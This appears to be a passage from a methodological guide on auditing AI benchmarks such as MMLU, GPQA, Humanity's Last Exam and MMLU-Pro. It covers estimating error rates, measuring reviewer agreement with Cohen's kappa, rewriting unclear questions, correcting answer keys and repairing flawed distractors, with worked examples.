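| Several correct answers | "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT" are both options | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | The key is Sydney | 1.42% |

Errors in real questions are often not obvious. A question on human ageing refers to a survey of older adults without identifying it, so even a specialist can't look up the result. Other errors are glaring, such as a virology question that suggests sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

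Because the reviewers gave each item only one label, the shares for the later types are probably too low. A question that is unclear and also has a wrong answer key counts only as unclear. Someone who relies on that label may reword the question and leave the key uncorrected. It is safer for reviewers to record every fault they find.

### How many MMLU questions are flawed

The reviewers read 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. Virology had the most flawed items, 57 of its 100. Of these, 33 had wrong answer keys, 14 had unclear questions and 10 had other faults. The logical fallacies sample had 26 flawed items and the college chemistry sample had 25. The reviewers found no errors in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics. Gema and colleagues estimate an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole, and they found that leaving out the flawed items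 changes how models rank in the worst subjects.

They also write that more than 9% of the examples they analysed are wrong, but the counts in their table add up to 338 flawed items, or 5.9% of the 5,700. The higher figure is probably left over from an earlier stage of the project that covered only 30 subjects, since parts of the paper still describe the dataset that way. A set of 30 subjects could have an error rate that high, as the 30 with the most errors in the final table average just over 10%.

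The remaining difference, between 5.9% and 6.49%, comes from weighting. The sample has 100 questions from every subject, but MMLU's subjects vary greatly in size. To estimate the overall rate, Gema and colleagues weighted each subject by its number of questions:

overall rate = Σ (Nₛ / N) × pₛ

Here Nₛ is the number of questions in subject *s*, N is the total (14,042 in the part of MMLU that was sampled), and pₛ is the share of the subject's 100 sampled questions that were flawed. Professional law has 1,534 questions, and 18% of its sample was flawed, which suggests about 276 flawed questions. Virology has a much higher error rate but only 166 questions, so it contributes about 95 flawed ones. In the unweighted sample, virology contributes three times as many flawed questions as law.

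Law accounts for about 30% of the roughly 912 flawed questions that this method predicts, so the overall estimate depends heavily on a sample of 100 law questions. Reviewers found 18 of those flawed, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 27%. If the true rate in law were 11%, the overall rate would be about 5.7%, and if it were 27%, the overall rate would be about 7.5%. These ranges reflect only sampling error and leave out reviewers' mistakes, which are harder to estimate.

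### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A second reviewer gives some idea of how reliable the verdicts are. However, the share of items on which the two reviewers agree is a misleading measure of reliability when most items are sound. For example, two people who each flag one item in ten at random will agree on 82% of items on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

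Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance if each reviewer flagged items at their usual rate but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose that two reviewers, Ana and Ben, read 100 items with these results:

| | Ben flags | Ben passes | Total |
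|---|---|---|---|
| Ana flags | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Ana passes | 6 | 82 | 88 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 items, flagging 8 and passing 82, so their observed agreement (Pₒ) is 0.90. By chance, both would flag an item with probability 0.12 × 0.14, or about 0.017, and both would pass it with probability 0.88 × 0.86, or about 0.757. The agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is therefore about 0.774. Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56.

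The 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all of it concerns items that neither reviewer flagged. At least one reviewer flagged 18 items, and both flagged only 8 of these. From the same verdicts, the team will report an error rate of 8% if it removes an item only when both reviewers object, or 18% if one objection is enough.

Gema and colleagues had three people label questions from five of the more error-prone subjects and calculated kappa in two ways. One measures agreement only on whether a question was flawed, and the other measures agreement on the type of error as well.

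| Subject | Flawed items in 100 | Kappa, flawed or not | Kappa, type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 13 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Virology | 57 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Gema and colleagues regard this as generally high agreement. It is nearly perfect in logic and chemistry, where a reviewer can often derive the answer. It is lower in human sexuality, where 11 of the 17 flawed items had unclear questions, and people differ over how much vagueness is too much. If two reviewers each flag 17 items in 100, a kappa of 0.64 means they agree on about 12 of them and each flags about 5 that the other passes. So the error rate for this subject could be from 12% to 22%, depending on how many of the disputed items the team counts as flawed. Gema and colleagues give no kappa for the other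 52 subjects.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when flaws are very rare. If two reviewers both pass 149 of 150 items and only one of them flags the last, they agree on more than 99% of the items, but kappa is 0. A team should therefore publish the counts from before adjudication alongside kappa. Kappa also doesn't reveal mistakes that the reviewers share. If both look at the key first and accept it too easily, kappa can be high even when the key is wrong.

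### How GPQA was validated

GPQA, the set of specialist science questions, is one of the few benchmarks whose makers built blind answering into the process from the start. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) hired 61 contractors who had PhDs or were working towards them. A contractor wrote a multiple-choice question and explained the answer. An expert in the same field tried to answer the question, then saw the writer's answer and explanation and gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question.

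A second expert answered the revised version in the same way. A revision can introduce a new fault, and someone who didn't suggest the change is more likely to notice it. Finally, three skilled people from other fields attempted the question. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and spent over half an hour per question on average.

These outsiders' failure to answer a question shows that it is hard to look up or to reason out without training. It is not evidence that the answer key is right, because everyone should fail a question with a wrong key, so only the experts' answers help check the key.

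The experts reviewing GPQA matched the answer key 65% of the time. Some of those who didn't match it recognised their mistake after reading the explanation. Not counting these clear mistakes as failures raises the figure to 74%, which is the basis for the estimate of GPQA's objectivity. The remaining quarter or so of the questions need not all be flawed, because an expert can be wrong without realising it. However, an expert who reads a confident explanation may give in too quickly, so some of the answers counted as mistakes may have been right.

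The full GPQA collection has 546 questions, and the commonly used main set has 448. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions for which the evidence is strongest. To qualify, a question normally had to be answered correctly by both experts and incorrectly by most of the outsiders. Rein and colleagues also admitted questions that the second expert had missed, if that expert's later comments showed that they had made a clear mistake or understood the explanation. Diamond is therefore slightly less strict than its usual description, "questions that both experts answered correctly". A question with two defensible options can also get through if both experts happen to pick the one in the answer key.

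GPQA paid question writers bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the outsiders failed. A writer who made a question harder by making it confusing risked losing the bonus for the experts' answers.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam had no comparable safeguard at the start. The exam has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, and about a quarter of them are multiple-choice. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and that the question went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

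Keeping only the questions that models fail removes easy questions, but it also raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly will not match a wrong key. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and that the models failed all of these. About 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that went forward, or 16%, would then have wrong keys. The 3% is invented, but the share of wrong keys rises whenever the filter is more likely to remove a question with a correct key than one with a wrong key.

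The reviewers who came next had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. They mostly checked whether the question was precise, closed-ended and suitable for the exam. Their instructions, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reproduce in the earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*, did not require them to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes. A reviewer can rarely solve a question at the edge of human knowledge independently in that time.

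*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a 2025 audit by Skarlinski, Laurent, Bou and White of FutureHouse, examined whether published research supported the answers and explanations for the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions. The team combined human review with FutureHouse's own AI literature tool, according to The Decoder's article *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. Of 150 questions, 29.3% had answers that directly conflicted with published evidence, 51.3% had answers that the evidence supported, and 19.3% had answers that depended on assumptions or opinions. If the last group were also counted as flawed, the rate would be almost half.

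FutureHouse reports plus or minus 3.7 percentage points as a 95% interval, but for 150 questions that is one standard error. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 37%.

FutureHouse blames the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong, which it thinks led to trick questions that confused even their writers. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer is oganesson. Researchers have made only a handful of oganesson atoms. In theory it should be a solid, and some chemists doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. Published lists of the noble gases on Earth also leave it out, so it is hard to call the answer correct.

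The exam's organisers had carried out audits of their own before release. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the student discussed it until they reached a consensus. After a first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems and then audited a new sample. They put the final rate of expert disagreement for the public questions at 15.4%. (The published article gives the size of each sample as 200, while the preprint gives 300.)

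The organisers responded to FutureHouse by running another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers for each question and a chance for its author to reply. The disagreement rate was about 18%, but it rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The higher rate is within the 95% interval for FutureHouse's 29%, so the two sides may have found a similar share of doubtful questions and differed mainly over how many experts must object before an answer is rejected. The comparison is loose because the organisers' subset included health questions and FutureHouse used a different standard of evidence.

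The organisers defend the stricter rule by pointing to cases where one reviewer knew something the others did not, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. This is a good argument for adjudication, since a single objection should start an investigation and it seems wrong to count it as an error before anyone has checked it. But the argument supports the 18% only if the discussions were fair, and authors who take part in seeking consensus may wear down a reviewer who is right.

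They also argue that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so the literature cannot confirm the answers. That may be true, but it makes the questions harder to defend. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes its answers as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", but nobody outside a laboratory can easily verify its unpublished results, so an independent reviewer could not confirm even a correct answer.

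They also say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers looked for proof of the answer in isolation. One question asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the official answer is nectar. FutureHouse objected because it could not find a record of this. The question's writer had reasoned that nectar was the best choice left because several of the other options were species found only in New Zealand, where no snakeflies live. This reasoning does not rule out fungus, which was also an option. Since the question asks what has been recorded, FutureHouse was right to look for a record. The argument is stronger for questions that openly ask for the best option, but it doesn't apply to the three-quarters of the exam that have no options.

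For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists closely reviewed 99 of the exam's text-only physics questions that required reasoning in several steps and a short exact answer. In 16 of them, the recorded answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers dropped 11 more questions during labelling, some because they were ill-posed or contradicted themselves. The 99 were not a random sample, so 16% is not an estimate for all the physics questions, but the errors show that the problem extends beyond biology and chemistry.

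## Rewriting unclear questions and correcting the answer key

Once reviewers agree that an item is flawed, an editor can try to repair it. The wording usually needs more work than the answer. Tu and colleagues analyzed the changes experts had made to 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks and counted 24 separate problems, 21 of them in the instructions.

Unclear wording also lowers models' scores. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to find questions that have no single interpretation without more context. The question in their title is an example, since it doesn't specify the sport, country or year. The language model classified 16% to more than 50% of questions this way, depending on the benchmark. Models did worse on these questions, but their scores improved when the researchers added the missing details without changing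 the recorded answers.

The reviewers of MMLU called only about 2.5% of its questions unclear. The benchmarks differ, but a strict reader can probably find something missing in many questions that most people answer easily. An editor should repair a question only if the missing detail could change the answer.

### Causes and repairs

The table gives the main causes of unclear questions, with examples that Gema and colleagues found in MMLU.

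| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing place | A psychology question asks who is legally responsible for minimum professional standards | Name the country |
| Missing date | "When was the current Dalai Lama born?" | Add "as of" and the year |
| Absent picture | A medical question has lost its photograph | Restore the photograph, or describe it |
| Earlier question | "Refer to question 15 for details on the squirrel population" | Copy the details into the stem |
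| Undefined term | A security question uses the abbreviation "TNC" | Write it out |
| No question | A flawed argument about Timothy, who is "spoiled" and therefore inedible | Restore the lost instruction to name the fallacy |
| Extraction error | 10¹⁶ appears as 1016 | Restore the exponent |

A missing condition often takes only a few words to add. Gema and colleagues praise an MMLU question about informal carers for including "(as of 2020)", because the facts about carers change. But a year is not always precise enough. Another question asks how many cups of coffee Americans drank "in the past week (as of 2013)" without specifying which week.

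Sometimes the stem has to name a population. The medical reviewers who worked with Truong and colleagues objected to questions about the "second most common" item because such rankings vary between places, institutions and years. Questions with numerical answers need to state the unit and how far to round. In one accounting question, the listed answer is $242,000 but the correct calculation gives $241,843. Asking for the answer to the nearest thousand dollars would solve this.

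The missing condition can also be a definition. The answers to some algebra questions depend on whether a ring (a set in which one can add and multiply) must contain an element that behaves like the number 1. Most modern textbooks require this, but the questions use a definition that doesn't.

In other subjects, the stem has to name a school of thought. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) presents IslamicTurathBench, an Arabic test of classical Islamic scholarship. Recognised scholars often give different valid answers to the same question, so the test's questions name the source, author or school where necessary. For example, one question asks for the stronger view in the Shāfiʿī school of law on whether a woman may act as agent in the divorce of her husband's other wife.

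If a question refers to a text or picture that is missing, the editor needs to find the original. An MMLU question on moral philosophy begins "If Thomson's conclusion is correct, then", and the editor has to trace the question to its textbook before naming the right article. Pictures are harder to restore in a test for models that only read text. A written description may remove the difficult part of the question, since a model that reads "a rash of target-shaped rings" no longer has to recognise the pattern.

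Even familiar words can make a question unclear. Experts revising the bioinformatics tasks had to specify what "average density" was averaged over, and they redefined a "frequency ratio" as a proportion. A request for "KEGG enrichment", a search for biological pathways that are unusually active in a dataset, could have meant either of two statistical methods that may give different results.

A question can also use a term tied to one book. An MMLU question asks what the "American multiplication table" meant, and the keyed answer is growth in the US population. The phrase is not a standard term in foreign policy. Truong and colleagues trace it to Congressman Andrew Kennedy, who reportedly used it in 1846. Adding his name and the year would make the question answerable, though few people would know the answer.

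Some question stems are incomplete. Two fill-in-the-blank macroeconomics questions in MMLU don't show where the blanks are. Several psychology questions offer options such as "I only" and "I and II only" but leave out statements I and II. Models can sometimes guess the task from the options, as they might if the options are names of fallacies, so a high success rate does not show that the stem is complete.

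Extraction errors can mislead reviewers about where the fault is. A high school mathematics item has the stem "A curve is given parametrically by the equations", and its options are numbers such as 2π. Truong and colleagues classify the key as wrong because none of the options is an equation. But the stem is almost certainly missing its second half, which would have given the equations and asked for a number, such as the length of the curve. The key may well be right, and an editor who trusted the classification might replace it.

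A college chemistry item has a similar problem. It asks how long the polarisation of some carbon nuclei takes to fall to twice its normal level. A formula from the stem has become option A, which pushes every other option down one place. The key is B, now 72.0 seconds, but the right answer is 56.6 seconds, now option C. Changing the key to C would make the scoring correct but leave a formula among the options. If the editor returns the formula to the stem, 56.6 seconds moves back to B and the key can stay as it is. (The item then needs a fourth option, because the original one was lost.)

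### The rule of least change

The more an editor changes a question, the more likely it is to become a different question with new faults. The editor should therefore first write one sentence stating what the question tests, then add only the missing condition. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai and colleagues similarly allowed only "minimal necessary edits" that preserve a question's objective.

Writing down what a question is meant to test helps to rule out repairs that make the answer key correct but change what the question tests. For example, one econometrics item in MMLU asks what to conclude if the test in "question 21" becomes two-sided, but it doesn't include question 21. The item was written to test whether someone can interpret a statistical test, so the better repair is to copy in the figures from question 21. One of the options is that there is not enough information to reach a conclusion,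 which is the right answer to the item as it stands. Making that option the key would take seconds, but the item would then test whether someone notices that something is missing.

Next, an expert who has not seen the item should solve the new version without the key, as the second expert did for GPQA. Revisions can introduce faults that nobody was looking for. *BenchMarker* compared GoldenSwag with the older benchmark it was filtered from. The share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%.

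The last check is whether the new wording gives the answer away. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) describes an automated version of this check, used on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A language model received each question with its answer and some background, rewrote the question to remove ambiguity, and answered the new version. The researchers scored how much the new question and answer differed from the originals, and how much each wording revealed about the answer. They discarded rewrites that differed too much or revealed more than the original did.

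Performance on the exam doubled, according to the paper's subtitle. Some of this gain probably came from clearer questions, but the model that rewrote them had seen the answers and may have left hints that the scoring did not detect. Human editors can also leave hints without noticing. Researchers can check for hints by giving the old wording to one group of people from outside the subject and the new wording to another. The second group should do no better than the first unless the new wording contains a hint or the old wording was misleading.

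### One item from start to finish

A high school mathematics item in MMLU has the stem "Factor 36 − 9x²". The table shows its options.

| Option | Equal to 36 − 9x²? | Factored completely? |
|---|---|---|
| A. (6 − 3x)(6 + 3x) | Yes | No |
| B. (−3x + 6)(3x + 6) | Yes | No |
| C. 9(2 − x)(2 + x), the key | Yes | Yes |
| D. 3(2 + x)² | No | Not applicable |

A, B and C are all factorisations of the expression, so the item has three defensible answers. Truong and colleagues' reviewer classified the key as wrong but also noted that only C is fully factorised. Changing the key to A or B would therefore make the item worse.

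The item tests whether someone can factor a quadratic expression completely, but the question omits the word "completely". It could be rewritten as "Factor 36 − 9x² completely over the integers." The phrase "over the integers" makes clear that whole-number factors count, since some definitions of factoring ignore them.

A mathematician who has not seen the options would take out 9 to get 9(4 − x²), then factor the bracket to get 9(2 − x)(2 + x), which matches C. A and B are now wrong because 3 still divides every bracket. The new wording does not reveal the method. "Take out the common factor, then factor the rest" would also leave C as the only right answer, but it would tell the test taker which steps to take.

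The distractors still need a separate repair because options A and B are the same expression with the terms in a different order. Someone who notices this can rule out both without doing any algebra.

### Three faults that look like a wrong key

Reviewers may reject the recorded answer because the key is wrong, because the right answer is missing from the options, or because the question asks for the best answer without a standard for judging which is best. Only the first problem calls for a new key.

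Some wrong keys are easy to correct. A computer security question in MMLU asks which of four options is not a classic security property. The three classic properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the answer is correctness, but the key says availability. In a GSM8K problem, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300. The total should be $2,180, but it is recorded as $2,280 because the solution adds $400 instead of $300.

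When no option is correct, the editor has to change the options or the question, because changing the answer key would only mark a different wrong answer as correct. A professional psychology item lost its correct option when software misread 0.12 as 0.42, and restoring the number fixes it. Newer discoveries left an astronomy item without a correct option, so it needs either a new option or a date in the question that makes an old option correct again.

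An algebra item that seems to have no correct option may only need clearer notation. It defines an operation on integers by a \* b = a + b + 1 and asks for the inverse of a. Combining any number with −1 under this operation leaves the number unchanged, so the inverse b must satisfy a + b + 1 = −1, which gives b = −2 − a. The answer key gives "(2+a)\*-1". If the star means ordinary multiplication, this equals −2 − a and is correct. If it means the item's own operation, it equals 2 + a and is wrong. Truong and colleagues conclude that the item has no correct answer, but rewriting the option as −(2 + a) would fix it.

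The stem of a best-answer item needs to include the standard for choosing the best answer. One word was enough for the factoring item. In medicine, the standard may be "most likely" or the name of a guideline. But sometimes the standard is a matter of opinion. A ThaiExam question describes a doctor who is running to an emergency when the national anthem starts and everyone is expected to stand still. The keyed answer is that the doctor should keep running but take a route where nobody will see. Truong and colleagues' reviewer thought running straight there was morally better, and attributed the key to the exam provider's emphasis on outward conformity. Changing the key would replace the provider's values with the reviewer's. If the provider has never published a standard, the editor cannot add one to the stem without inventing it.

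When a question's wording conflicts with its answer key, an editor can change either one. In one GSM8K problem, a $20,000 car loses value at a constant rate of 21% per year, and the model must find its price after three years. The key gives $7,400, calculated by subtracting 21% of the original price each year. The usual reading is 21% of the current value, which gives 20,000 × 0.79³, or about $9,861. The editor could correct the key to $9,861, or keep $7,400 and change the wording to "loses 21% of its original price each year".

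Correcting the key makes it match the normal meaning of the question's words. Rewording the question instead keeps the arithmetic that the writer intended for schoolchildren, and is probably the better repair for a test of basic arithmetic. Doing both would make the key wrong again.

### Evidence for changing a key

To correct the key, the editor needs evidence that other people can check, not just a reviewer's conviction that the key is wrong. The right kind of evidence depends on the question.

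In mathematics, logic and much of physics, the best evidence that an answer is correct is a full derivation. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark whose contributors had to write out a solution to each question. This was meant to make them think their questions through, and the solutions were not used to score the models. In several cases, contributors found a mistake while writing a solution and corrected the answer. They could also read each other's solutions, and the discussions that followed led them to fix more errors, some of them major.

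The original source is the best evidence of a copying error. All of MMLU's electrical engineering questions come from one website, and comparing them with the site revealed two answers that had been copied incorrectly. But a source only shows what its writer considered correct. Some of MMLU's questions about logical fallacies come from a set of online flashcards that includes a "solid slope" fallacy, and Gema and colleagues could find no other mention of it. Even if the answer key matches the flashcards, that answer is unreliable.

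For questions about current practice, the editor should use the guideline in force and record its date. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses items in which one option fits the current guideline and another fits an older one. Each option may have been correct when its guideline came out, so an item like this has a single right answer only if the test taker knows which year it refers to.

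An outdated answer key can penalise models for having newer knowledge. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models updated with newer medical knowledge on several sets of questions. Every updated model scored lower than the original model on the lung cancer set, which had outdated keys.

Answer keys are hard to keep up to date, even for a test designed around current rules. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy. Its key for a question on rheumatic fever was out of date before any model was tested, and a check meant to catch such cases missed it. The prompts mention Australia but give no date. One general practitioner wrote all the keys, and a planned review by two other specialists had not taken place. If the keys were wrong for two of the leading model's answers that were marked correct, that would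 be enough to change the benchmark's conclusion.

Agreement among models is not enough to justify changing the answer key, because models often share mistakes. If twelve models' answers differ from the key, an editor has good reason to look for a derivation or a source, but should change the key only after finding one that shows it is wrong.

### The two wrong keys in a statistics exam

In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 90 questions (73 of them multiple-choice) from four statistics exams. When at most one model's answer matched the key, they checked the question by hand against the original exam materials.

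They found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam from the Arkansas Council of Teachers of Mathematics (ACTM). For question 6, on which kind of inference a study allows, they changed the key from "neither type of inference" to "population inference". For question 13, on listing three sampling methods in the right order, they changed it from "simple random, stratified, convenience" to "stratified, simple random, convenience". The exam has only 25 multiple-choice questions, so a model that had given both new answers would gain 8 percentage points.

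The corrections are plausible, but McGee and colleagues print only the old and new answers, without a derivation or an explanation of whether the exam's own key was wrong or someone had copied it incorrectly. A published correction should include both so that readers who disagree can check it.

The other questions that models almost never answered correctly had correct keys. Some were hard, some depended on images, and others needed a result from an earlier question, which the models never saw because they received each question separately. Seven of the ACTM exam's 28 questions needed an earlier result. McGee and colleagues left these questions unchanged and marked a model wrong if it replied that it lacked the information, although this was a reasonable reply. Copying the earlier result into each question would have fixed them.

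### The IslamicTurathBench audit

IslamicTurathBench underwent a larger audit before its release. Its 3,465 questions consist of 2,276 multiple-choice questions, 417 open questions about a supplied passage, and 772 open questions that models must answer from memory.

Gaben and colleagues ran models on a draft of the test and flagged a question if two leading models both scored badly on it, if the two language models grading open answers disagreed by at least half the scale, or if the question did not seem to match its passage. This produced 525 flags on 462 questions. Experts re-read all 462, corrected 112 and left 350 unchanged. About three in four flagged questions therefore needed no correction, so the team was right to treat a flag only as a reason to re-read the question.

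The 112 corrected questions received 246 corrections between them.

| Correction | Number |
|---|---|
| Question reworded | 82 |
| Reference answer revised | 78 |
| Scoring rule changed for a question answered from memory | 58 |
| Distractor revised | 13 |
| Multiple-choice key changed | 12 |
| Passage lengthened or shortened | 3 |

As in the bioinformatics tasks, rewording was the most common repair. Many questions needed more than one change. For example, an editor who narrows an open question to one school of law may also have to remove the other schools' views from the reference answer.

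Only 25 of the 112 corrected questions were multiple-choice, so these totals should not be read as error rates for multiple-choice tests. Corrections were made to about 1% of the multiple-choice questions and about 7% of the open questions. Open answers are harder to specify, but open questions could also be flagged in more ways, so the true difference may be smaller. The audit did not cover the 3,003 unflagged questions.

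The experts did not delete any questions. Gaben and colleagues preferred to revise a question when they could, partly to preserve the balance between subjects and levels. Since every question comes from a particular book, an editor can usually settle a dispute by naming the book. Still, it is a little surprising that all 112 could be saved, and the wish to keep the test balanced may have made the experts reluctant to delete any. The project's own professors had also already approved the questions, so the audit did not replace a review by someone new to them.

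### Should unclear questions stay in the test?

One argument for leaving unclear questions alone is that real users also leave out dates, forget attachments and use words loosely, so a model that can answer only clear questions will be less useful than people would expect from its score.

Models answer incomplete questions less accurately. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out what the question was about. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions. It was right only on the complete version in 97 of these and only on the incomplete version in 20, so accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower on the incomplete versions. A model's score on clear questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles unclear ones.

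But an ordinary benchmark can't measure this either, because the best response is often to ask what the user means, and the benchmark gives no credit for that. In the same study, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete prompts. A multiple-choice test would count all of these responses as errors and reward a model that guessed correctly what the writer meant. The accidental faults in a benchmark also don't represent the unclear questions that users write. Few people ask about "equation 16" without including it, although students pasting in their homework probably do something similar.

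It is better to put unclear questions in a separate test and label them as unclear. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026) presents such a test, in which models receive incomplete questions about tables of data and can ask for the missing details over several turns. A language model reworded the questions to sound more natural, but it was not allowed to use certain column names because these would have revealed what was missing.

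An editor who repairs an unclear question can keep the old wording and test a model on both versions. The difference between the model's results shows how much the missing detail matters.

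## Checking and replacing the wrong options

A question with a clear stem and a correct key can still have faulty distractors, so reviewers need to check each distractor separately. This takes much longer when a question has ten options instead of four.

### Auditing one distractor

The reviewer first tries to defend the distractor as correct. Writing down the best case for it helps, because people who know the key tend to dismiss the other options too quickly. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) includes an example item from its benchmark that asks what causes the colours in a soap bubble. The key is "interference", and one of the nine distractors is "reflection". Light reflects off both surfaces of the soap film, and the colours appear because the reflected waves interfere. Reflection is therefore part of the cause, and a physicist could reasonably defend it as an answer.

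Next, the reviewer compares the distractor's meaning with the key and the other options, asking whether one could be true while the other is false. If not, they are equivalent. Gema and colleagues give a synonym of the key as a typical reason for a question to have several correct answers. A distractor can also be true because it is vaguer than the key. If the key says that an adult human has 206 bones, "more than 200" is also correct. If two distractors mean the same thing, a test taker can rule out both because neither can be the only right answer.

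The reviewer then asks who would choose the distractor and why. Another MMLU-Pro question is where most short-period comets come from and how we know. Of its seven options, only the key mentions the Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. A model that knows where the comets come from will get it right even if it doesn't know the evidence. A better distractor would name the Kuiper belt but give the wrong evidence. A question about how much more light a telescope gathers than an eye includes the option "N/A", which probably doesn't match any mistake a test-taker would make.

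Reviewers check grammar and length last, since the earlier checks often lead to rewording. One item collected by *BenchMarker* has a stem that ends in "the" and an option that reads "mars", so the option doesn't fit the sentence. Length can give away the key because writers add qualifications to make the correct answer exactly right and take less care over the distractors.

The table lists the main faults. The examples about wool, probability and blood also come from *BenchMarker*, and the one about bones is invented.

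| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| True under some reading | An item asks where to get something woollen that nobody can wear, and both "fabric store" and "clothing factory" fit | Replace one with a place that has no wool |
| Partly correct | "Reflection" as the cause of a soap bubble's colours | Remove it, or ask which process strengthens some colours and weakens others |
| Equivalent to the key | "Does not change" when the key is "zero" | Remove or replace it |
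| Overlaps with the key | "More than 200" when the key is 206 | Use a wrong number, such as 186 |
| Implausible | A probability of 1.5 | Use the result of a common miscalculation |
| Reveals the key | "Who has blood and parents?", where "person" is the only option that could be a "who" | Add distractors that could be a "who", such as a robot |

A replacement has to pass the same four checks. If nobody can think of a good one, it is better to leave the list shorter.

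### The atomic-number item

A wrong option that is equivalent to the correct answer can ruin a good item. *SR-OPSD* (2026), a paper on a model-training method, reproduces a physics item from MMLU in its original form. An element emits one alpha particle, and its products then emit two beta particles. The item asks how much the atomic number changes, and the options are zero, minus 1, minus 2 and plus 1.

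The atomic number is the number of protons in the nucleus. Emitting an alpha particle removes two protons, and emitting a beta particle adds one because a neutron turns into a proton. One alpha and two beta emissions therefore change the atomic number by −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so the key, "zero", is correct.

The original distractors are good ones, because each matches a mistake that someone might make. A person who forgets the beta particles gets minus 2, and a person who counts only one of them gets minus 1. Someone who thinks an alpha particle takes away one proton gets plus 1. (Models can reach these answers in stranger ways. One of the models in *SR-OPSD* subtracts 1 for the alpha particle, adds 1 for the beta particles and still reports a decrease of 1.)

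A language model wrote extra options for MMLU-Pro, and to one question it added "does not change". This means the same as the correct answer, "zero", but the test marks it wrong. *BenchMarker* attributes the lower accuracy on this question to models splitting between the two answers.

The size of the effect depends on how the models split. Let *k* be the share of models that know the atomic number stays the same, and let *s* be the share of those models that choose "zero". If the other models guess evenly among ten options, the share marked right is:

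ks + (1 − k) / 10

Suppose that 80% of a strong group of models know the answer, and 50% of a weaker group.

| Item | Strong group | Weaker group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "zero" is correct (s = 1) | 82% | 55% | 27 points |
| Models that know the answer split evenly (s = 0.5) | 42% | 30% | 12 points |
| Models that know the answer all choose "does not change" (s = 0) | 2% | 5% | −3 points |

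With an even split, the strong group loses 40 points and the weaker group 25, so the item distinguishes them much less well. In the last case, the stronger models score lower than the weaker ones, so the item would have a negative item-total correlation. In practice, *s* may be above one half because "changed by zero" is grammatical and "changed by does not change" isn't. The item would then partly reward attention to grammar.

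The simplest repair is to delete "does not change". If the test needs a tenth option, "plus 2", the answer of someone who forgets the alpha particle, is safer than "minus 4", the answer of someone who thinks each beta particle lowers the atomic number by 1. "Minus 4" fails the first check because physicists sometimes use "beta particle" for a positron as well as an electron, and emitting a positron does lower the atomic number by 1. "Plus 2" is wrong for either kind of beta particle. If it is already on the list, nine options are enough.

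### How MMLU-Pro went from four options to ten

Wang, Ma and colleagues built MMLU-Pro because the best models' scores on MMLU had bunched at around 86–87%. They suspected that using only three distractors let models find shortcuts to the answer. They also wanted more questions that required reasoning and fewer with errors.

MMLU-Pro first ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly, which left 8,051. It then added science and mathematics questions from a website and two other benchmarks. Many of these had no options, so GPT-4-Turbo extracted a short answer from each solution and wrote three wrong options.

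GPT-4-Turbo then wrote six more distractors for each question. The prompt specified "plausible but incorrect" options and included one example, about the United Nations Security Council. It had no instruction to compare the new options with the correct answer or to name the mistake behind each one. Either instruction might have prevented the option "does not change".

Experts reviewed the questions in two phases. In the first, they checked the answers and removed questions that lacked information, needed a picture or did not suit the multiple-choice format, such as requests for a proof. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro searched for options marked wrong that might be correct, and the experts decided which ones to remove.

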